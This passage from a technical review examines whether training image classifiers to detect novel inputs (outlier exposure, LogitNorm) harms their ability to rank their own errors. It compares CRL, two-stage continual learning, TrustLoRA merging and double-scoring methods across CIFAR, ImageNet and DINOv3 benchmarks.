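The first stage can use CRL, the ranking loss that SURE includes and SURE+ drops. In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) wanted confidence to follow the probability that a prediction is correct. That probability is unknown, so they estimated it from how often each image was classified correctly during training. The estimate is rough because successive predictions for the same image are not independent. Images classified correctly more often showed a whole object on a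 clear background, while those classified correctly less often showed only part of an object or included unrelated things.

The network classifies every image once per pass anyway, so keeping the records costs almost nothing. Comparing all pairs in a batch would be slow, so CRL compares each image with the next one and the last with the first. For a batch of $b$ images, where image $b+1$ means image 1, the total loss is

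$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{b} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRL}}(x_i, x_{i+1})$$

Each pair of images adds to the ranking loss the amount by which its gap in confidence falls short of its gap in records. Suppose a batch contains a sharp cat, a blurred cat and a frog, with records of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 and confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90. The two cats add 0.30, the blurred cat and the frog add 0.35, and the sharp cat and the frog add 0 because their records are equal. The first two pairs push the blurred cat's confidence down. If every confidence equalled its image's record, the ranking loss would be zero. Moon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 without tuning it.

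CRL lowered AURC in all nine combinations of dataset and network that Moon and colleagues tested. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, AURC fell from 87.24 to 73.59, and about 70% of that drop came from better ranking. CRL also improved novelty detection when the known images were CIFAR-10 or house numbers. For a ResNet110 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting Tiny ImageNet images as novel rose from 82.59% to 86.25%. However, Zhu and colleagues found that novelty AUROC fell slightly on the harder CIFAR-100.

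### Training for both at once

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet110 networks simultaneously with CRL and LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logits. In the appendix to *RCL*, they repeated the experiment with the flat-minimum method FMFP in place of CRL. All AUROCs are in percent.

| Training | Error AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Novelty AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Error AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Novelty AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
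|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.43 | 89.86 | 84.80 | 73.29 |
| LogitNorm | 87.88 | 94.23 | 79.37 | 82.19 |
| CRL | 93.61 | 91.13 | 86.92 | 71.97 |
| CRL and LogitNorm | 91.53 | 91.86 | 86.00 | 73.97 |
| FMFP | 94.01 | 94.13 | 86.86 | 72.91 |
| FMFP and LogitNorm | 84.12 | 91.38 | 73.16 | 84.12 |

Adding LogitNorm to CRL improved novelty detection slightly but made errors harder to detect, with AURC rising from 6.56 to 8.50 on CIFAR-10 and from 76.93 to 80.42 on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as worse than ordinary training at detecting errors, but in their table it is better on both tasks. They also report an error AUROC below that of ordinary training across a range of LogitNorm temperatures on CIFAR-100. That range includes the temperature used for the table, so the two results conflict.

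The damage is much clearer with FMFP. On CIFAR-100, adding LogitNorm raised novelty AUROC by 11 points but nearly doubled AURC, from 67.91 to 126.87. On CIFAR-10, it worsened performance on both tasks. A trade-off should improve at least one of them, so part of the problem may be that this combination trained badly.

Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing average confidences on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training, CRL and FMFP all give novel images higher average confidence than misclassified known images, while LogitNorm and OE do the opposite. This order matters only for novelty AUROC, and is irrelevant to a system that should reject both kinds of input.

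A failed joint run is also only weak evidence that two objectives are incompatible. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to translate English into both Romanian and French. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 on the two losses gave the best test results for both languages, while nearly equal weights did significantly worse. In another experiment, choosing the learning rate from a coarse grid caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed.

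Zhu and colleagues varied LogitNorm's temperature but do not report varying the learning rate or the balance between the two losses. Even trying every balance might miss a good solution. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that, for linear networks, minimizing a weighted sum of losses cannot in general reach every optimal trade-off, where improving one task must hurt another.

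### Protecting what the network has learned

The simplest way to separate the objectives is to switch from CRL to LogitNorm partway through training. On CIFAR-100, some switching points improved both tasks over ordinary training. But the right moment is hard to know in advance, and novelty detection remained well below that of LogitNorm alone. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed Reliable Continual Learning, which has three steps:

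1. Train a network with CRL or FMFP for 200 passes.
2. Fine-tune it for ten passes on the same images with the LogitNorm loss, plus a penalty for changing important weights.
3. Average the starting weights and the weights after each of the ten passes, counting all eleven sets equally.

If $\theta_i^*$ is a weight's value before fine-tuning and $\theta_i$ its current value, the loss in the second step is

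$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LogitNorm}} + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

$F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's probabilities for the training labels respond to a small change in that weight. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the value Zhu and colleagues use, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss if $F_i = 0.01$ but only 0.01 if $F_i = 0.0001$. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changes weights with small $F_i$. The formula in *RCL* doesn't square the change in the weight, probably by mistake, since a linear penalty would reward moving every weight downwards.

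The standard version doesn't freeze any weights or require outliers. Zhu and colleagues usually compute $F_i$ from cross-entropy, but they recommend the CRL loss when the records are available. With cross-entropy, the penalty protects the class probabilities and preserves the ranking of errors only indirectly.

The table shows each network before and after the second stage. The combined AURC is for tests with equal numbers of errors and novel images.

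| Dataset and network | First stage | Error AUROC, before | Error AUROC, after | Novelty AUROC, before | Novelty AUROC, after | Combined AURC, before | Combined AURC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CRL | 93.61 | 93.59 | 91.13 | 94.33 | 15.98 | 14.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | FMFP | 94.01 | 94.34 | 94.13 | 94.81 | 11.60 | 9.98 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CRL | 94.51 | 94.84 | 93.16 | 97.01 | 9.39 | 6.72 |
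| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | FMFP | 95.90 | 95.71 | 96.51 | 96.80 | 4.75 | 4.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | CRL | 86.92 | 86.14 | 71.97 | 80.95 | 139.17 | 123.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | FMFP | 86.86 | 87.11 | 72.91 | 79.12 | 132.87 | 122.69 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CRL | 88.63 | 88.46 | 76.70 | 82.24 | 111.84 | 104.33 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | FMFP | 90.09 | 89.35 | 79.85 | 83.11 | 92.64 | 93.65 |

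Novelty AUROC rose in all eight cases, by up to nine points, while error AUROC never fell by more than 0.8. Combined AURC improved in every case but the last. On CIFAR-100, the two-stage ResNet110 had almost the same error AUROC as joint training of CRL and LogitNorm (86.14% against 86.00%), and its novelty AUROC was seven points higher. With FMFP, the two-stage network was 14 points better on errors but five points worse on novelty.

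How two-stage training compares with OpenMix, which blends known images with outliers, depends on the network. In separate experiments on CIFAR-100, OpenMix with ResNet110 scored 85.83% on detecting errors and 75.95% on detecting novelty, both below the two-stage network that started from CRL. With WideResNet, it scored 89.06% and 84.88%, slightly worse on errors than the two-stage network that started from FMFP but better on novelty.

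Zhu and colleagues also tried the reverse order, adding misclassification detection to a network already trained for novelty detection. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, this gave a combined AURC of 134.48, worse than the usual order but better than ordinary training (143.68). In the usual order, using OE instead of LogitNorm as the second stage lowered combined AURC to 119.07 when the first stage was CRL and to 116.64 when it was FMFP. OE can therefore be useful as a second stage even though it harms misclassification detection when used from the start.

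On 200 ImageNet classes, applying the second stage to an ordinarily trained ResNet50 raised novelty AUROC only from 86.29% to 87.88% and left error AUROC unchanged at about 90.4%. LogitNorm alone reached a higher novelty AUROC, 91.80%, but a lower error AUROC, 86.91%.

### How much the protection adds

An ablation for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 separates the penalty from the averaging. Every row starts from the same CRL network.

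| Second stage | AURC, known classes | Error AUROC | Novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.93 | 86.92 | 71.97 |
| Average of first and last weights only | 77.76 | 86.52 | 78.90 |
| Penalty and full averaging | 80.56 | 86.14 | 80.95 |
| Full averaging, no penalty | 82.59 | 85.68 | 82.73 |
| Penalty, no averaging | 87.14 | 85.38 | 82.24 |
| Neither | 90.73 | 84.50 | 84.02 |

Fine-tuning without averaging or the penalty undid CRL's gain in error detection, but performance fell only to about the level of ordinary training. The resulting network still beat one trained with LogitNorm from the beginning, by five points on error detection and nearly two on novelty detection. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using LogitNorm briefly on an already trained network. Averaging alone did slightly better on both tasks than the penalty alone.

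Freezing part of the network has a similar effect to protecting it. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned only the batch-normalisation layers, AUROC was 87.16% for misclassification detection but only 72.85% for novelty detection. Fine-tuning only the last block of layers gave 86.16% and 77.34%, respectively.

They also replaced the penalty with other methods from continual learning, the study of how networks learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Distillation, which trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, gave a combined AURC of 125.66, close to the penalty's 123.90. A method that adds new parameters for the second stage gave 114.87, so giving the second ability its own parameters may work better than protecting shared ones.

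### Separate updates for separate failures

Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, take this further by storing each ability in a small update to a frozen network. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a layer's output $Wx$ with

$$(W + BA)\,x$$

$W$ holds the original weights and stays fixed. $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, but at rank 4, $B$ has only 2,048. Zhu and Zhang leave $A$ at its random starting values and train only $B$.

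They train one update with AugMix and a loss that penalises different predictions for an image and two distorted copies of it. This is meant to help with corrupted images of known classes. The other update uses OE to help with novelty. They then add a weighted average of the two to the network:

$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{AugMix}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{OE}}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, but a user can change it to shift the balance without retraining, or remove the updates to recover the original network. Subtracting the OE update from a network weakened its novelty detection but had little effect on its error detection, which suggests the two abilities are at least partly separable.

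Zhu and Zhang tested a ResNet-18 on 90 mixtures, each pairing one of 15 kinds of corruption with one of six novel datasets. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results at the mildest corruption strength, where errors are misclassified corrupted images.

| Training | Accuracy | AURC, corrupted known images | Error AUROC | Novelty AUROC | Combined AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.08 | 134.63 | 84.74 | 69.44 | 163.66 |
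| AugMix update | 70.48 | 102.55 | 84.52 | 75.39 | 141.23 |
| OE update | 63.96 | 147.07 | 83.69 | 82.41 | 147.40 |
| Both (TrustLoRA) | 70.25 | 107.13 | 83.95 | 83.51 | 129.64 |

The merged network kept nearly all of AugMix's accuracy and detected novelty better than either update alone. But it ranked errors no better than ordinary training did, so its lower AURC on known images comes from higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it ranked errors better, with an error AUROC of 91.40% against 88.61%, but its novelty AUROC was 2.4 points lower than the OE update's. On clean CIFAR-100 images, error detection was slightly worse until Zhu and Zhang merged in a third update trained for flat minima.

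TrustLoRA also had a lower combined AURC than OpenMix (134.18) and Reliable Continual Learning (155.85) in the CIFAR-100 test. The comparison gives TrustLoRA an advantage, because it trains specifically for distorted images and Reliable Continual Learning uses no outliers.

Zhu and Zhang conclude that merging works better than training with both losses at once. At the mildest corruption strength, joint training had a combined AURC (lower is better) of 138.92, against 129.64 for TrustLoRA, but at the next strength joint training did better (142.66 against 149.14). Joint training also changed every weight in the network, so a fairer test would train a single low-rank update on both losses.

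Merging may work better with some training methods than others. *DisTaC* (2025) reports that merging networks trained for eight image tasks gave 70.4% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 51.0% after label smoothing and 52.3% after mixup. Label smoothing and mixup both lower confidence on known images, and OE may too.

### Compatible objectives or a compromise

The success of two-stage training has two possible explanations. The objectives may be compatible, so that a network can fully learn both if it first reaches the right region of weights. Or the second stage may stop at a compromise, where the network has gained much of LogitNorm's novelty detection but has not yet lost much of CRL's error detection.

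The CIFAR-100 ablation looks more like a compromise, since the versions that detected novelty better almost always detected errors worse. Changing $\lambda$ from 100 to 100,000 also shifted the balance between the tasks, but combined AURC stayed between 121.7 and 125.0. On CIFAR-10, the second stage sometimes improved both, which suggests that the two abilities are compatible, but weight averaging could explain the improvement. SURE+, the recipe of Li and colleagues, improved both tasks in a single stage, so joint training can work with other objectives.

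Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, used a design that could distinguish between the explanations. They trained a network on one task, then continued from the same weights either on a second task alone or on both together. Training on the second task alone made the network worse at the first. The copy trained on both tasks performed well on both, and the first task's loss stayed low everywhere along the straight line between its weights and those learned on the first task.

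The equivalent ablation would start from one CRL network and fine-tune some copies with LogitNorm alone and others with CRL and LogitNorm together. All copies would need the same number of passes and the same averaging, and the copies fine-tuned with both methods would be tried with a range of loss weights and learning rates. Other networks would be trained with both methods from scratch and tuned equally carefully.

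If a jointly fine-tuned copy kept CRL's error AUROC of 86.9% and reached the 84.0% novelty AUROC of unprotected fine-tuning, the two objectives would be compatible at that level. Training in stages would matter only if the networks trained from scratch could not match that result. If error detection instead got worse in every copy as novelty detection improved, even with longer fine-tuning, the second stage would be finding a compromise between the two abilities.

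## Is the damage in the network or in the score?

The two explanations differ on whether the features of a network trained with OE still contain the information needed to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. If OE only mixes evidence of novelty into the class probabilities, that information may still be in the features, and a better confidence score could recover the ranking. But no score computed from the features could recover it if training removed the information about how hard each example is.

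### A worse score on an unchanged network

Changing the score can harm misclassification detection more than OE does. Two post-hoc scores, energy and max logit, usually detect novelty better than MSP. Max logit is the highest logit, and energy, negated so that higher means more confident, is $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Zhu and colleagues computed both for ordinarily trained networks, so the first three columns of the table cover the same predictions, and only the last involves different training. All figures are error AUROC in percent.

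| Dataset and network | MSP | Energy | Max logit | OE training, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 84.72 | 85.00 | 90.02 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 90.47 | 90.60 | 93.09 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 89.21 | 89.57 | 91.44 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 76.80 | 77.73 | 83.81 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 85.05 | 85.62 | 86.36 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 78.03 | 79.14 | 84.25 |

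For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, switching to energy lowers misclassification detection by 5.4 points, while OE lowers it by 0.1. With the same network on CIFAR-100, energy also raises novelty AUROC by less than OE does, 2.2 points compared with 12.1.

An example with two images and three classes shows how the scores disagree. The first image looks strongly like both a cat and a dog, and the second looks moderately like a cat but not like either of the other two classes.

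| Logits | Energy score | Max logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 0 | 10.47 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.995 |

Energy and max logit rank the first image higher, although the network is almost undecided between two classes. MSP ranks the second higher. The definitions of the two scores give

$$\log\sum_k e^{z_k} = \max_k z_k - \log(\text{MSP})$$

At a fixed top logit, the energy score therefore rises as MSP falls, which is the wrong direction for detecting errors. The last term is at most $\log K$, or 2.3 with ten classes, so the energy score stays close to max logit and gives similar results.

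High logits are a reasonable sign that an image resembles the training data, but a familiar-looking image can still lie between two classes. The ordinary loss also does not control the overall level of the logits. The damage here is entirely in the score, because returning to MSP restores the original ranking. OE is harder to judge, because the damage appears even when MSP is the score.

### Repairs that need no retraining

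MSP can also be the faulty score. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compared scores computed from the logits of 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. One classifier, EfficientNet-V2-XL, was accurate, but MSP ranked its errors so badly that no threshold brought the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. After they tuned the score, the same network could accept 55.3% of images at a 2% error rate.

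Their preferred repair was logit normalisation, which also helped the networks trained with label smoothing. With an exponent of 2, it gives the undecided image in the example a score of 0.44 and the other 0.82, ranking them in the same order as MSP. Tuning the score took as little as one labelled image per class. After they did this for every classifier, accuracy almost entirely determined how well each one performed when it could reject predictions. Many apparent differences between networks were therefore differences in how well MSP suited them. It is not yet known whether the same repair works after OE.

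Some alternatives add little to MSP. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild distortions to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and measured how much the predicted label and confidence changed. On frozen convolutional networks, this score had an error AUROC 5.7 points lower than MSP's and needed 8 to 15 times the computation.

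They trace the result to the margin between the top two logits. If a distortion changes the logits by a vector $\Delta$, it can flip the prediction only if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \ge \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The undecided image has a margin of 0.5, so a change of length 0.35 could flip it, while the other would need a change of at least 4.24. The margin therefore already contains most of the information that a flip provides. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than chance.

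The distortions did add information when the original confidence was misleading, for example on noisy images or on images altered to fool the network. They might also do so for a network trained with OE, but Kalita and Singh's experiments don't cover that case.

### Two scores and two thresholds

A system can also keep MSP to detect errors and use a second score to detect novelty. Li and colleagues call this double scoring. The system accepts an input only if its novelty score passes one threshold and its confidence score passes another.

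Suppose we add the truck, which the animal classifier labels "horse" with an MSP of 0.98, to the classifier's six predictions. Any MSP threshold that rejects the truck also rejects the frog, the bird and the dog, which the classifier labelled correctly. If a novelty score rejects the truck instead, an MSP threshold of 0.6 can accept all four correct predictions and only one error, the deer.

Li and colleagues measure the benefit in two ways. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are correct predictions, with recall, the share of all known-class inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly:

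$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example, the best single MSP threshold accepts everything except the blurred cat, so precision and recall are both 4/6 and F1 is 67%. With the novelty score, precision rises to 4/5 and F1 to 73%. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves.

DS-AURC extends combined AURC to two thresholds. Many pairs of thresholds can accept the same share of known images, so DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage $u$ and averages over all coverages:

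$$\text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min_{\text{coverage}(\tau_n,\tau_c)=u} \text{risk}(\tau_n,\tau_c)\,du$$

Here $\tau_n$ and $\tau_c$ are the novelty and confidence thresholds. The table gives results for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. "Alone" means the score replaces MSP, and "with MSP" means it is the novelty score used alongside MSP.

| Second score | Near, alone | Near, with MSP | Far, alone | Far, with MSP |
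|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 | 202.4 | 368.1 | 367.6 |
| Energy | 205.8 | 198.0 | 345.8 | 342.0 |
| Entropy and feature size (SIRC) | 198.5 | 196.5 | 349.5 | 348.5 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 220.8 | 197.3 | 347.1 | 334.7 |
| Feature correlations (Gram) | 536.1 | 201.1 | 548.6 | 313.1 |

The best second score lowers the combined figure by about 6 with near novelty and by 55 with far novelty. The small gain on near novelty is unsurprising, because no tested score detected it much better than MSP did. The highest novelty AUROC on near novelty was 81.2%, against 80.8% for MSP.

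Gram is by far the worst score in the table when used alone, with a far-novelty AUROC of only 70.7%, compared with 79.3% for MSP. Yet it is the best score to combine with MSP on far novelty. A likely reason is that Gram flags some strange images to which MSP gives high confidence. A novelty threshold only has to remove those images, and MSP can rank the rest.

Retraining and adding a second score help with different kinds of novelty. On far novelty, the ordinary network with Gram does about as well as SURE+ with MSP alone (313 against 314). On near novelty, SURE+ does much better (173 against 196). Combining SURE+ with the nearest-neighbour distance lowers its far-novelty figure to 253.

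### How optimistic the double scores are

These gains are best cases, because DS-F1 and DS-AURC use thresholds chosen on the test images. A second threshold can never make either measure worse, since it has no effect when set low enough to accept everything. Even pairing MSP with itself lowers the figures by 0.2 and 0.5, so very small improvements mean little.

In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as the novelty and then applied them to handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, which limits unusually large activations inside the network. Double scoring reached an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.9% for ReAct alone and 24.4% for MSP alone. Thresholds chosen on the digits gave 31.9%. The wrong thresholds therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, over five times the 1.1 points that double scoring gained over ReAct alone. The best MSP threshold fell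 from 0.927 on the CIFAR-10 images to 0.371 on the digits, so a system that meets an unexpected kind of novelty may gain much less from double scoring than the table shows.

They report that ViM, another novelty score, gives a DS-AURC of 198 with near novelty when MSP measures confidence, but 673 when the two scores swap roles. The second figure is probably a calculation error. By their own definition, swapping the scores should change nothing, because the system accepts an input only when it passes both thresholds. The figure also contradicts their guarantee that double scoring is never worse than MSP alone. The error AUROCs that Zhu and colleagues measured are better evidence for keeping MSP as the confidence score.

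A second score also helps to locate the damage from other training methods. With MSP alone, CutMix's DS-AURC was 55 higher (worse) than ordinary training's on near novelty and 59 higher on far novelty. When both networks also used the nearest-neighbour distance, the near-novelty gap shrank to 19, and CutMix was 22 better on far novelty. Much of CutMix's apparent damage therefore came from relying on MSP alone rather than from the features. But DS-AURC counts misclassified and novel images together, so the improvement may be only in novelty detection. Li and colleagues leave combining double scoring with OE or OpenMix to future work.

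### The missing test on frozen features

A direct test would freeze a network trained with OE, fit a new error predictor on its features and compare it with one fitted the same way on a standard network. If both predictors ranked errors equally well, the OE network would still contain the information needed to rank them, but MSP would not capture it. If the OE network's predictor were worse by about as much as its MSP was, OE would have removed that information, or at least made it inaccessible to that kind of predictor.

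Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, come closest to this design. They froze trained classifiers and recorded the last-layer features and sorted softmax probabilities for each image. They fitted a linear classifier on these to separate correct predictions from failures, which included misclassified, novel, corrupted and deliberately altered images. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 97.3% for all four kinds of failure together. They also applied the method to networks that the inventors of OE released.

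Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of OE, because the standard and OE networks came from different sources and differed in more than their use of outliers. The standard CIFAR-10 network also made only 475 errors on the test set. With an equal number of correct predictions added, five-fold cross-validation leaves 760 images to fit a linear rule with 2,058 inputs. Such a rule can usually separate 760 images perfectly even if their labels are random, so the comparison could easily miss or exaggerate a difference of one or two points.

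Other learned predictors show that a standard network's features can hold more information about its errors than MSP captures. ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate confidence, using the classifier's mistakes on its training images. In the VGG-16 results that Zhu and colleagues cite, it raised error AUROC from 91.18% to 92.05% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.85% to 87.17% on CIFAR-100. The approach fails when a classifier makes almost no mistakes on its training images, so the frozen-feature test would need images that neither classifier had trained on.

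A failed recovery would be weaker evidence than a successful one. Trust-Score, which compares the classifier with a nearest-neighbour classifier, reached only 87.87% and 84.41% on the same two tasks. MSP did better, so Trust-Score missed information that was available. Researchers would therefore need to try several kinds of predictor before concluding that OE had erased anything.

The fine-tuning recipe of Hendrycks and colleagues could produce a matched pair by training one copy of a trained network for ten more epochs with outliers and another copy for ten more without them. CIFAR-100 is the better dataset for this, because OE's harm is clearer there and a network with 73% accuracy makes about 2,700 errors on the test set. The experiment would first need to check whether such brief fine-tuning lowers error AUROC with MSP at all, since most measurements of the harm come from networks trained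 with outliers throughout.

The two copies would also make different mistakes, some easier to detect than others. Comparing the predictors only on images that both copies label identically would remove this difference. Fitting the predictors on earlier layers as well would show where any loss occurs. If the ranking recovered only from earlier layers, OE would have discarded the information near the output, and a separate confidence branch attached before that point could still use it.

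## Does the trade-off hold beyond small image benchmarks?

Most of the evidence that OE makes errors harder to detect comes from CIFAR's small images and networks trained from scratch. A trade-off exists only if OE improves novelty detection and worsens error detection, and either effect could change with larger images, more classes or a pretrained network. Researchers have tested the first effect more thoroughly than the second.

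### Outlier exposure loses most of its gain

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) first confirmed that OE works well on small images. With 300,000 random images as outliers, OE raised a CIFAR-10 network's average novelty AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6%. Wang, Vaze and Han then trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, and tested them on classes absent from training. Each test has an easy half and a hard half, and the hard classes resemble the known ones more closely.

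The outliers were either scene photographs from Places or 15 million web photographs from the YFCC15M collection. The table gives novelty AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs, using the highest logit as the score.

| Known classes and novelty | Standard | OE, scenes | OE, web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.28 | 82.42 | 79.37 |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.05 | 75.58 | 72.55 |
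| Birds, easy | 88.29 | 79.16 | 75.19 |
| Birds, hard | 79.33 | 73.83 | 70.28 |
| Cars, easy | 94.03 | 91.02 | 84.03 |
| Cars, hard | 82.24 | 78.69 | 71.34 |
| Aircraft, easy | 90.65 | 88.38 | 74.20 |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.55 | 79.19 | 66.63 |

Using scenes as outliers helped slightly on ImageNet and hurt everywhere else. Using web photographs hurt in all eight tests, by up to 16 points, so a larger and more varied set of outliers did not prevent the harm. Zhang and colleagues had also found that outlier exposure made new bird species and aircraft models slightly harder to recognise as novel.

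Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training outliers resemble the novel images in the test. They measured this by finding, for each novel image, its $K$ nearest training outliers in the network's feature space:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{K\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(z_i,\, z_{i,k}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of novel images, $z_i$ is the feature vector of the $i$th one, scaled to length 1, and $z_{i,k}$ is that of its $k$th nearest outlier. OE detected novelty less well as this distance grew, and a second measure of distance gave the same result. The 300,000 random images contain close matches for the textures and scenes in the usual CIFAR tests. Outliers that cover everything an ImageNet classifier might be given are much harder to collect.

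A correlation across a few datasets could have other causes, but the same study also included a test on a small benchmark in which only the outliers changed. OE did worse when web photographs from YFCC15M replaced the 300,000 random images, so image size and network depth cannot be the whole explanation.

A reject class has the same weakness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a ResNet-18 learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

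### What remains to be traded

When OE improves novelty detection only slightly, even a small loss in error detection may outweigh the gain. In Cen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, OE lowered error detection by 1.7 points and raised novelty detection by 5.4, so it gave a net benefit when there were at least about 8 novel images per 100 known ones. If the loss on ImageNet were also 1.7 points but the gain were only 1 point, a network with 76% accuracy would benefit overall only with at least about 40 novel images per 100 known ones.

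This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the loss in misclassification detection could shrink too. On 200 ImageNet classes, Kim and colleagues found that OE improved novelty detection by less than two points, and they saw no sign that it harmed the ranking of errors. Wang and colleagues did not measure error AUROC, so their experiments cannot show whether the loss returns with all 1,000 classes.

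The trade-off is clearer for LogitNorm, which does not depend on a choice of outliers. In the *RCL* test on 200 ImageNet classes, LogitNorm raised novelty AUROC by 5.5 points and lowered error AUROC by 3.5 points, so the trade-off persists for this method on larger images.

Zhu and colleagues also tested error detection on the full ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 that reached 70.20% accuracy and a ResNet-50 that reached 76.14%. They report that popular calibration and novelty methods were worse at detecting errors than ordinary training with MSP, as on CIFAR. But they describe the methods as a group, and many novelty methods only compute a different score from a trained network. The result therefore shows that the general pattern holds on ImageNet, but not how much of it comes from training.

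### Known classes with an unfamiliar appearance

A deployed classifier must also handle familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as a cat in fog or a drawing of a cat. These inputs still have a correct label, so they are not novel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that OE cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on such inputs by over 10% and also lowered its accuracy on ordinary test images.

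A loss of this size matters for error detection even if the ranking stays the same. If accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, for example, the lowest possible AURC would rise from about 12 to 34 by Geifman and colleagues' approximation. The system would have to hand over many more images to keep the same error rate.

The loss in accuracy depends on how the network learns from the outliers. On corrupted images, the small OE update in *TrustLoRA* lowered accuracy by only about two points, and OpenMix raised the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network by almost ten. So a network can train on outlier images and still classify degraded inputs accurately, at least on CIFAR.

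Wang and colleagues devised a measure for this situation, called outlier-aware accuracy. It counts a decision as correct if the network accepts an image and labels it correctly, or if it rejects an image with a changed appearance that it would have mislabelled. Suppose a network receives ten images with a changed appearance and would label seven correctly. If it accepts six of those seven and rejects two of the other three, eight of its ten decisions are correct and its outlier-aware accuracy is 0.8.

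With MSP as the score, outlier-aware accuracy averaged over all thresholds was 0.661 after ordinary training and 0.623 after OE with web photographs. This metric is close to a test of error detection, since it counts a rejection as correct only if the network got the image wrong. But it also falls when the network makes more mistakes, so the lower figure does not prove that OE damaged the ranking of images by MSP.

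### Fine-tuning a large pretrained network

Li and colleagues repeated their comparison of training recipes on DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on images without labels. They fine-tuned it with each recipe for 20 passes over ImageNet. The near-novelty images came from ImageNet-21K and the hand-checked NINCO set. The far-novelty images came from collections of plants and animals, textures, and general photographs. All results in the table use MSP.

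| Fine-tuning | Accuracy | AURC, known classes | Novelty AUROC, near | Novelty AUROC, far | Combined AURC, near | Combined AURC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.89 | 28.28 | 81.69 | 90.63 | 168 | 48 |
| Mixup | 87.01 | 29.91 | 80.54 | 89.44 | 173 | 53 |
| RegMixup | 87.07 | 28.26 | 80.54 | 88.91 | 169 | 53 |
| CutMix | 87.12 | 27.93 | 80.33 | 89.07 | 170 | 52 |
| AugMix | 87.72 | 25.84 | 81.77 | 91.04 | 164 | 45 |
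| SURE | 87.94 | 24.30 | 82.70 | 91.50 | 157 | 42 |
| SURE+ | 88.49 | 22.54 | 83.05 | 92.56 | 156 | 38 |

The trade-offs seen on CIFAR-100 mostly disappear with DINOv3. On CIFAR-100, RegMixup lowered AURC on the known classes by about 10 but weakened far-novelty detection. With DINOv3, it still weakened novelty detection but left AURC unchanged. SURE made novelty harder to detect on CIFAR-100, but with DINOv3 it improved both novelty detection and misclassification detection.

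SURE+ again had the best result in every column. Roughly a third of its AURC improvement over standard fine-tuning comes from higher accuracy and the rest from better ranking. RegPixMix raised far-novelty AUROC by 5.8 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 0.2 here.

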